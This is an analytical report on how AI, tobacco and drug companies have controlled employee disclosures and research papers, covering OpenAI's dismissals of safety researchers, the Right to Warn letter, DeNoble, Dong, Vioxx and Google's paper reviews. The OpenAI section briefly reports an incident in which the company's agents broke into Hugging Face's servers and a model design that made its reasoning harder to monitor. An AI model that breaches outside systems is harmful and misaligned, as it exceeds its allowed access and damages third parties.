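OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave on a podcast that June. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said this angered the company's leaders and led to an official warning.

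Several months later OpenAI objected that Aschenbrenner had shared a different document, about preparations for safety and security, with three outside researchers. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that asking outsiders for comments was normal at the time. The company told him that a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028 was confidential. He replied that OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years.

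OpenAI had something of a case on this last point, since a competitor or investor might learn more from an internal planning date than from a public research goal. But if this line really was the most sensitive thing in the document, dismissal seems a harsh penalty.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly that it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo he had sent to its board. By his account, the confidentiality dispute was minor and would not have led to his dismissal without the memo. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment, but it told the *New York Times* the following month that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Neither side has published a document that would settle the matter.

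Aschenbrenner also said that a company lawyer had asked about his loyalty to the company and what he was doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding Altman's return. This gives some reason to suspect that OpenAI had other motives for dismissing him, though investigators looking into a leak might also ask about a suspect's loyalties.

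### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping AI systems monitorable, so that people can notice bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

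OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began with a leak to *The Information*, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind the company's Astra model that improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which drew on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

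Some of them had set messages to disappear. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the *Journal* also reported that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for such conversations but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but these messages also remove the record of what someone shared, which hurts an innocent employee as much as it hurts an investigator.

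OpenAI first said that three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for *The Information*'s article and said they did not know who was. They argued they had no motive, because the article undermined their own attempts to get AI companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs.

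The letter and the researchers' posts on social media describe three different grounds for dismissal. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed specific reasons.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher was given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies for an unprecedented investigation |
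| Jasmine Wang | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers and believed that senior leaders supported the work |

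Korbak said he received his reason verbally and never in writing. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked. Both accounts could be accurate if a manager mentioned METR in the meeting but the company's main concern was Greenblatt. Neither side has said that this is what happened.

OpenAI responded to the letter on 9 October. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quotes the company's claim to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI has promised in writing not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, and it denied retaliating in this case. It said it encouraged critical debate about safety and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

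Critics found the timing hard to reconcile with that assurance. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) notes that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The three writers, who support AI whistleblowers, conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

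This criticism is fair if Korbak's account of the METR complaint is complete, but weaker if the main problem was design details sent to Greenblatt in private chats. A company can let an evaluator see sensitive material under agreed terms and still object when staff send such material to someone else. The criticism fits Wang's dismissal least well, because the reason she reports does not involve evaluators.

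Some evidence also weighs against the idea that OpenAI simply gets rid of safety advocates. According to the three researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for government support in slowing automated AI development when necessary. A company that wanted to punish employees merely for agreeing with such views would have had hundreds of targets. The three worked more closely with outsiders than most of those signatories did, which is compatible with either a real breach or a wish to limit outside scrutiny.

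### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a detailed model design, which a competitor could use, or a general remark that newer models were harder to monitor. The company also has not explained which written rule each person broke, or what the breach "beyond" the letter was. The researchers mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them. The source of the article in *The Information* is also unknown.

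OpenAI's treatment of other employees who shared similar material would help show why it dismissed these three. If staff who sent comparable details to academics or business partners got only a warning, it would be more plausible that OpenAI dismissed the three for their safety work. If the company routinely dismissed people for such sharing, its own explanation would be more plausible. Employment lawyers often look for such comparisons because an employer may retaliate against a critic by punishing a real breach that it would have overlooked in someone else.

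OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the details. Publishing them could expose the secrets it accuses the researchers of mishandling, or compromise the privacy of other people involved in the investigations. But withholding them leaves remaining staff without a clear idea of what is forbidden. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Korbak and Balesni in 2026 offered almost the same defence, that they had been careful with sensitive details and had followed the norms of the time. Either staff repeatedly misunderstood OpenAI's rules, or the company enforced rules it had not explained well.

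Staff who face an unclear rule will avoid some conversations that their employer would have allowed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff have 100 useful conversations a year with outside safety experts, of which five would breach the rules. If a dismissal scares staff out of half of these conversations because they cannot tell which are allowed, it prevents two or three breaches and about 47 legitimate exchanges. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, which it could do without revealing anything about its models.

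Conversations between employees and outside evaluators matter because evaluators depend on the company for access. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of METR's audit and limited the data to a single week of the agents' activity. When access is that narrow, an employee who explains what the data mean, or mentions that other data exist, can greatly improve an outside review, but is also at greater risk of sharing more than the company agreed to.

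### The Right to Warn letter

The signatories of the June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had tried to set general rules for such disputes. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
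2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

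Only the fourth principle directly overrides a confidentiality agreement. It would apply only after staff had tried an adequate anonymous process, if one existed. Even then, they would have to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI responded that it agreed that rigorous debate is important and that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

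Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the letter on social media. He thought whistleblower protections should exist in some form, but that the fourth principle would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He argued that disclosures from a frontier laboratory could be dangerous even when well intentioned. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected them to reveal what they heard.

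Achiam's reading leaves out the letter's conditions, which don't let employees disclose information at will. But he was right that employees would apply those conditions themselves, deciding whether a process is adequate, whether it has failed and how much confidential detail the public needs. An employee who misjudges any of these can't take back the information once it is disclosed.

The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of people who can act alone, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 300 employees know something dangerous, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If each employee also needed the agreement of an independent reviewer who makes the same mistake 1% of the time,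 the chance would fall to about 3%. These figures are invented, and a reviewer who hears the same persuasive argument won't be fully independent, but a second opinion would help even if it were much less reliable.

A reviewer might also suppress sound warnings. Wrongly blocking a tenth of them would do limited harm, but a reviewer whose job depends on the company might block nearly all. By this arithmetic, review by the outside organisation in the letter's second principle is better than leaving the decision to individual discretion or to management.

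### How real the security threat is

Achiam's concern about dangerous information is stronger at an AI company than it would have been at Brown & Williamson. Wigand's account of nicotine could embarrass executives and cost them money, but it didn't give anyone a new way to hurt people. Details of an AI company's defences might give someone a new way to do that, and model weights certainly could.

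People do try to steal confidential information from AI companies. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details about the design of its technology. On 9 October 2026, eight days after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights.

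None of these cases involved a warning to the public. The Right to Warn principles would not have protected Ding or the hacker, and a stricter confidentiality agreement would hardly have stopped people who were willing to commit crimes. But the cases show that hostile buyers or governments want this information, so an honest employee who publishes technical details may give them what they would otherwise have to steal.

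The danger of disclosure depends mostly on what someone reveals and to whom. An employee can usually warn that a model failed a safety test without publishing the prompts that broke it, and does not need to reveal the model's weights. The Astra case is harder, because the design that made the model's reasoning less visible was also a competitive secret. Even there, the safety concern could to some extent be disclosed without the design. Koch and his co-writers note that OpenAI's own published paper on GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor.

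Regulators and vetted specialists can receive more detail than a newspaper, but they need secure systems and their own duties of confidentiality. Greenblatt is an outside expert rather than a competitor, so even if OpenAI's suspicion is correct, the security risk was probably smaller than if the information had been published. Some risk would have remained, since a personal phone may be easier to hack than a company's systems.

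Security can also be a reason to protect people who speak up. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 hack but did not tell the public. Aschenbrenner's memo warned the board that the company was vulnerable to theft of the secrets that confidentiality agreements are meant to protect. If his account of the dismissal is right, OpenAI punished him for a warning that could have made those secrets safer and that he had shared only with people entitled to see it.

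## Company control of research papers at tobacco and drug firms

Wigand and the staff OpenAI dismissed got into trouble for what they told other people. An employer that controls its scientists' papers can act earlier, while a finding is still in a draft or an unfinished experiment. The company chooses which questions to fund. It may own the data, so a scientist who leaves can't take them. It can refuse to approve a manuscript, order the author to withdraw one that a journal has accepted, or close the laboratory.

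What outsiders can later find out depends partly on when a company steps in. Once a journal has accepted a paper, its editor and reviewers have read the work and may notice if it is never published. If the company never funds the experiment, there is no paper for outsiders to notice is missing. The best-documented cases of suppression therefore tend to be those in which the company acted late, which may make companies look clumsier than they usually are.

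### Nicotine experiments at Philip Morris

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, in April 1980 to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. DeNoble testified in the US government's lawsuit against the company that the aim was a safer cigarette (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*). Philip Morris wanted a chemical relative of nicotine with the same rewarding effect on the brain but without the harm to the heart and blood vessels. DeNoble, his colleague Paul Mele and a few assistants screened several hundred candidates, so they needed a good way to tell whether a rat found a substance rewarding.

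DeNoble and Mele's most important test let rats dose themselves with nicotine. Each rat had a tube in a vein and two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other started a pump that injected the drug. Pharmacologists call a drug a reinforcer if rats press the lever for it more and more, and keep doing so. At least three earlier papers had described such experiments with nicotine, but those researchers had used food to get the rats started, which made it hard to tell what the rats were pressing for. DeNoble and Mele managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. Their rats pressed for nicotine alone, and pressed more often when the doses were smaller.

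The scientists then gave the rats one of two blocking drugs. Mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, stopped the rats from dosing themselves, but hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, did not. The rats were evidently pressing the lever for what nicotine did to their brains.

Rats in the Philip Morris study gave themselves nicotine, which supported the view that it is addictive but didn't prove it. Self-administration is one sign that people may abuse a drug, but nicotine was a weak reinforcer compared with cocaine, and the rats behaved normally when the scientists took it away. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine* reported that the researchers had concluded in 1983 that nicotine was addictive. That goes further than the account of DeNoble, one of the researchers, who had written memos explaining to managers that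 a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive.

DeNoble said that the nicotine withdrawal experiment was the only study his managers encouraged him to publish. A 1983 memo recommending him for promotion described its result as "Most important for PM and the industry", because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. The result was genuine, but it would have misled readers who saw only that study from the laboratory. Managers refused to let the laboratory publish a study, designed by Mele, in which rats came to need higher doses for the same effect. They also kept secret, under the code name E-44, the laboratory's work on acetaldehyde, another component of smoke. Acetaldehyde and nicotine were reinforcing together at doses too small for either to be reinforcing alone.

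DeNoble submitted the self-administration paper for publication review in the autumn of 1982. It went through the research managers and, he thought, to the legal department in New York. The company approved it in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review and scheduled it for September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. As far as he could remember, one of them said that the work was sensitive and the timing wrong. By then, lawyers had spent months in the laboratory copying its records because the industry expected lawsuits. The company could reverse its approval when its legal position changed, so approval had given DeNoble little security.

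That November the president of Philip Morris USA came to watch the rats press the lever and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told the scientists to expand the laboratory. On 5 April managers closed it and had DeNoble kill the animals, saying that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he went back the next week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone. The order to expand suggests that some managers still valued the research three months before the company ended it.

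DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date. He asked in 1985 for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. In 1986, without permission, he and Mele spoke at two scientific meetings and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. A company lawyer wrote to DeNoble twice, warning in the second letter that any further breach "will result in action being taken". One paper, on where in the brain nicotine acts, had already gone to press. They withdrew the other, the self-administration paper, for the second time, and no journal had published it by the time DeNoble gave evidence in the government's case.

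DeNoble had reason to resent Philip Morris, and parts of his account rest on his memory of old conversations. But the court exhibits include his annual reports, the promotion memo, the 1985 refusal and both letters from the company's lawyer, so the main sequence of events is well documented.

### What the release from confidentiality added

Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble around February 1994, and he told them about his secrecy agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that David Kessler, head of the FDA, revealed the study's existence to a congressional subcommittee on 25 March. DeNoble met officials privately over the following weeks. Philip Morris then released him and Mele from their confidentiality agreements, and they testified in public on 28 April, two weeks after the tobacco executives' sworn denials to the same subcommittee.

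The release gave the public new knowledge without any new research. Philip Morris had dismantled the laboratory ten years earlier, and the two scientists had known about the experiments and their suppression all along. The public already knew that the paper existed, and the journal's editor had told reporters that the company forced its withdrawal. But the editor could not explain the experiments first-hand or describe how the laboratory closed, and could not have known about work that the scientists never submitted, such as the acetaldehyde studies.

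The harm from the delay is harder to estimate. Experts told the Deseret News that the paper would have been the first and best of its kind in 1983, five years before the US surgeon general declared nicotine addictive. A single paper on rats would probably not have changed that official judgement. But it would have given other scientists a better test to build on, and lawyers suing tobacco companies evidence from a company's own laboratory.

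### Betty Dong's levothyroxine study

Betty Dong worked for the University of California, San Francisco, so a drug company could control her paper only through a contract. The company, Flint Laboratories, made Synthroid, the leading brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. In *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Rennie (1997) describes how Flint approached Dong in 1987 to show that Synthroid was better than its competitors. She seemed a promising choice because she had recently published a letter favouring brand-name versions.

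Under the contract, signed in May 1988, the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Dong assumed this was routine. University policy prohibited such a veto, but the university did not yet review all research contracts centrally, and nobody removed the clause.

Each patient in the study took four versions of levothyroxine, two brand-name and two generic, in random order, with at least six weeks on each. The main investigators did not know which version a patient was taking. By the end of 1990 they had found that the four were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbed them to the same extent and at the same rate, within the FDA's limits. They estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other versions could save $356 million a year.

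Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed defects and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university inquiries found only minor, easily corrected problems. Dong sent the paper to *JAMA* in April 1994, and the journal accepted it that November after consulting five reviewers. She withdrew it on 13 January 1995, 12 days before it was due to be published. University lawyers had assured her that such clauses had never stopped a paper, but a new lawyer, worried about the damages Boots might claim, told her that the university would not defend the authors if the company sued. Boots denied threatening to sue.

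Dong and her colleagues could not publish their own interpretation of the data, but the company had the data and was free to publish them. Its employees did so that year in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They did not credit the university team, and after adjusting the figures they concluded that the drugs were not therapeutically equivalent.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. That November the FDA told Knoll, which by then owned Synthroid, that it had misbranded the drug, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed later that month to stop blocking the paper, and *JAMA* published it in April 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the company apologised but still argued that the study was poorly designed. By August Knoll had tentatively settled with people seeking compensation, and it told the Daily Bruin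 (1997) that settling was the prudent way to avoid years of litigation.

The study was published more than six years after it ended, but the veto directly caused only the last 27 months of delay. If the team's estimate of savings was right and every patient could have switched at once, that 27-month delay cost patients and insurers about $800 million. The true figure must be lower, because doctors do not all change their prescriptions immediately.

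Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, said that he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". His objection had some scientific basis. Rennie accepted that the study was imperfect because it found similar average levels of a key hormone across the four drugs, while individual patients' levels differed. He noted that this might matter when a patient switches drugs. But a company can make that argument in print and let doctors judge, as Knoll finally did in the same issue of *JAMA*.

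Dong's findings mainly affected what people paid for a drug, while Nancy Olivieri, another university researcher Rennie discusses, was worried about patients' safety. She was testing a drug meant to remove excess iron from the body and found iron building up in patients' livers. She reported this at a scientific meeting despite a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, which disputed her interpretation and tried to stop the talk. Even after breaking the agreement, she became more cautious when her lawyer advised her not to speak to Rennie because she might be sued.

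### Merck's own analyses of Vioxx

A company that runs a trial and writes the paper itself controls the paper without needing a veto. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of the risk to the heart. Doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to *Author's Reply* (Kravitz, 2006). Researchers later compared Merck's published papers with internal documents disclosed through lawsuits.

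Two trials tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The published papers gave figures for deaths but no statistical test of the difference between the groups, and both described the drug as "well tolerated". In April 2001, Merck's own pooled analysis of the two trials had found a significant increase in deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx. *Reporting bias in medical research*, summarising a review of the documents by Psaty and Kronmal, says that Merck neither published that analysis nor gave it to the FDA in a timely way. Merck continued to sell Vioxx for almost three and a half years after the analysis.

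A third trial, called ADVANTAGE, shows how little the named author of a company paper may know. Jeffrey Lisse, the paper's first author, said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and wrote the first draft, which he then edited. The published paper left out the deaths of some participants. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that when a reporter asked Lisse about one death that Merck staff had debated internally, he replied that he had relied on the heart data the company presented to him. Freeing such an author from every contract would reveal little, because the people who could have corrected the paper worked at Merck and had access to the full data.

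Merck rejected the criticism in a 2006 letter, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*. Its representative Michael Heinley called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said that the company's marketing had been accurate about risks as well as benefits. The letter is short and general, and it does not discuss the 2001 analysis. The best evidence in Merck's favor is that it ran APPROVe, the trial that finally ended sales. According to Kravitz, the results convinced everyone of the danger, including Merck.

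Estimates of the harm vary. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts American deaths at about 10,000, while *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000. Neither figure shows how many people would have lived if Merck had published its analysis in 2001, because some doctors would have kept prescribing the drug.

### How often companies hold a veto

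Researchers have tried to measure how common this control is by reading trial protocols, the detailed plans that investigators submit to an ethics committee before they recruit patients. In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, a Danish version of their *JAMA* study, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994–95, along with 44 protocols from 2004. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that they used Danish files because they could not get access to protocols in Britain.

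Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read 647 protocols for trials with company involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on 42 Danish trials approved in 2012–13.

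| Study | Trials examined | Powers the company held |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 from 1994–95 | Owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both: 22. Other constraints: 18 |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 with a publication agreement, 2000–03 | Could block a paper or at least review it: 393. No constraint: 39. Terms in a separate document: 24 |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 from 2012–13 | Could review papers: 30. Could delay them: 21. Could require authors to follow its comments: 13 |

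These constraints were no rarer in 2004 than five years earlier, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). In the 2004 protocols, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61% of trials.

The figure of 393 out of 456 trials, or 86%, combines company vetoes with rights to review and comment, so it doesn't show how often companies held a veto. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but the protocols' wording was too ambiguous. The distinction matters because a veto can prevent a trial's results from being published, while a right to comment can be harmless. Paludan-Müller and colleagues give a more useful breakdown, although their sample is small. Companies could review papers in most of those trials but could dictate changes in fewer than a third.

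Readers of medical journals seldom learned about these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found journal articles for 268 of the trials whose terms they could see, and 197 of those articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but for 18 of these, the protocol gave the company a right to block or review the paper.

None of this shows how often companies used their powers. Gøtzsche and colleagues chose their older sample from published trials, so it could not include any that a company had completely suppressed. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether a company had interfered. In their sample, researchers published 61% of the trials in which the company could block or review papers, and 72% of those with no constraint. But only 39 trials had no constraint, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Most of those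 39 also had academic rather than company sponsors, which could affect publication in other ways.

Surveys can give more direct evidence of how such powers are used. Rennie cites a survey of 2,100 American life scientists by Blumenthal and colleagues. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results for more than six months, and 28% of those, or about 5% of all the scientists, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether companies or the scientists had wanted the delay. The true share may be higher, because respondents had to admit to conduct that their colleagues would disapprove of.

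### The missing antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) started with a nearly complete list of trials and checked which ones had been published in journals. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, state in advance how it will analyse the results, and submit those results whether good or bad. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for matching articles. They also wrote to the companies about trials they couldn't find.

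| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 positive ones, or 94%, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The average effect size, which measures how much more patients improved on the drug than on placebo, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs did work better than placebo, but the missing trials made their benefit look larger than it was.

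Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the 22 missing trials or journals had rejected them. Editors like positive results, but the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that a third of the trials it published in 2003 were negative, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. That journal had been making a deliberate effort to publish negative trials since 2002, so other journals may have accepted fewer of them, especially in the 1990s.

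Rejection by journals is a poor explanation for the 11 trials published as positive. In each, the drug had failed on the main outcome the company had specified in advance, and the article presented a different result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed result. The authors or the company must have chosen what to report, though perhaps to improve the chances of acceptance. The share of trials left unpublished also varied by drug, from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. This hints that companies behaved differently, but each drug had only a few trials.

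Some companies replied that they posted results on their websites or listed unpublished trials in online registries, Medical News Today reported. A determined researcher might have found some of the missing data there, but few doctors would have known to look. The FDA had the data all along, so the failure was mainly in not informing doctors and patients. The study measured only whether the drugs worked, and companies may treat evidence of harm differently.

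Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, most of which companies had tested after trial registration became common. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%.

Protocols show what companies were allowed to do, and the FDA comparison shows which results went unpublished, but neither shows how many went unpublished because of a company's veto. To find that out, researchers would need the contract, the result and the correspondence about the manuscript for the same set of trials. So far they have mostly seen such correspondence when a lawsuit or an angry author made it public.

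### Reasons to review a paper before publication

Companies have legitimate reasons to see a paper before it is published. Publishing an invention can destroy the right to patent it, so a company may need time to file first. Its staff may know the product well enough to catch a mistake that outside reviewers would miss. In a trial run at many hospitals, one hospital's results can be misleading on their own, so the sponsor may ask investigators to wait for the combined analysis. Kasenda and colleagues accept the arguments about patents and combined results, but only as grounds for a limited delay.

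A short delay can serve these purposes. The University of California's policy, for example, gave a sponsor 30 days to comment on a paper and another 60 if a patent application was needed. Boots had all of Dong's results by the end of 1990, so even if it had taken the full 90 days for each of several drafts, it could have raised every objection years before she withdrew the paper.

A company that believes a paper is wrong may reasonably want more time before publication, because a mistaken claim about a medicine can hurt patients before anyone corrects it. But the company also profits from finding mistakes in results it dislikes. When the university asked Boots for specific allegations of unethical research to investigate formally, Boots did not reply. An independent reviewer with a deadline could tell a serious error from a pretext, and *JAMA*'s five reviewers had in effect already done so.

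Philip Morris had a weaker case for holding back research. DeNoble accepted that companies do so to develop a product or secure a patent, but said that his rat studies had "nothing to do with the product". The company said it closed the laboratory because of its position in lawsuits. That reason would apply to almost any evidence that cigarettes were harmful, for as long as people kept suing.

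## Company control of research papers at technology and AI firms

Turner and colleagues could find unpublished antidepressant trials because drug companies had to report them to the FDA. No regulator keeps a comparable list of experiments at technology companies. Outsiders usually learn that a company blocked or altered a paper only when a researcher complains, a co-author works elsewhere, or a court releases documents.

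### From draft to release

Google's procedure is the best documented. Its researchers need permission before they send a paper to a journal or conference. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in December 2020 that the standard review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, Google added another review for "sensitive topics". Researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing such a topic.

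A draft may therefore face several kinds of reviewer. Technical reviewers ask whether the work is sound, and lawyers ask whether a sentence could hurt the company in court. Policy and communications staff consider how politicians and journalists will react. Managers may ask whether the paper would help a competitor. Google researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers about one of their papers.

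When a paper needs several approvals, any one reviewer can block it. If four reviewers each independently approve 90% of papers, only about 66% of papers will get past all four. Reviewers also have reason to be cautious, because a company is more likely to blame them for an embarrassing paper they approved than for a harmless one they delayed.

### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that now powers chatbots. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft discussed the energy used in training, the difficulty of checking huge collections of text for bias, the neglect of other research in favour of ever larger models, and how easily fluent text can fool people.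 The draft built on other researchers' work, so trade secrets were hardly the issue, but Google had a commercial interest in the technology because its search engine already used a language model.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant research, including recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the researchers had given Google only a day to review it before submitting it to a conference. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular, according to Fortune (2020). Google asked her to withdraw the paper, and she set conditions for staying. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

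Dean's complaint about timing is reasonable, since nobody can review a long paper properly in a day, but missing research is a weak reason to demand withdrawal. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said she was open to adding more, and the conference had its own reviewers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

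"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published anyway in March 2021. Four of its six authors worked at Google, but Bender was a tenured university professor and had her own copy of the draft. If all six had worked for Google, they would probably have had to choose between the paper and their jobs.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google's list of sensitive topics included China, Israel, the oil industry, Covid-19, self-driving cars and bias in Google's own services. Dave and Dastin found three papers for which reviewers had asked authors not to portray the company's technology negatively.

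One paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version said they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed all references to Google products. In a second paper, authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

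The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reported that Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, emailed hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 about "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Carlini said they had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content.

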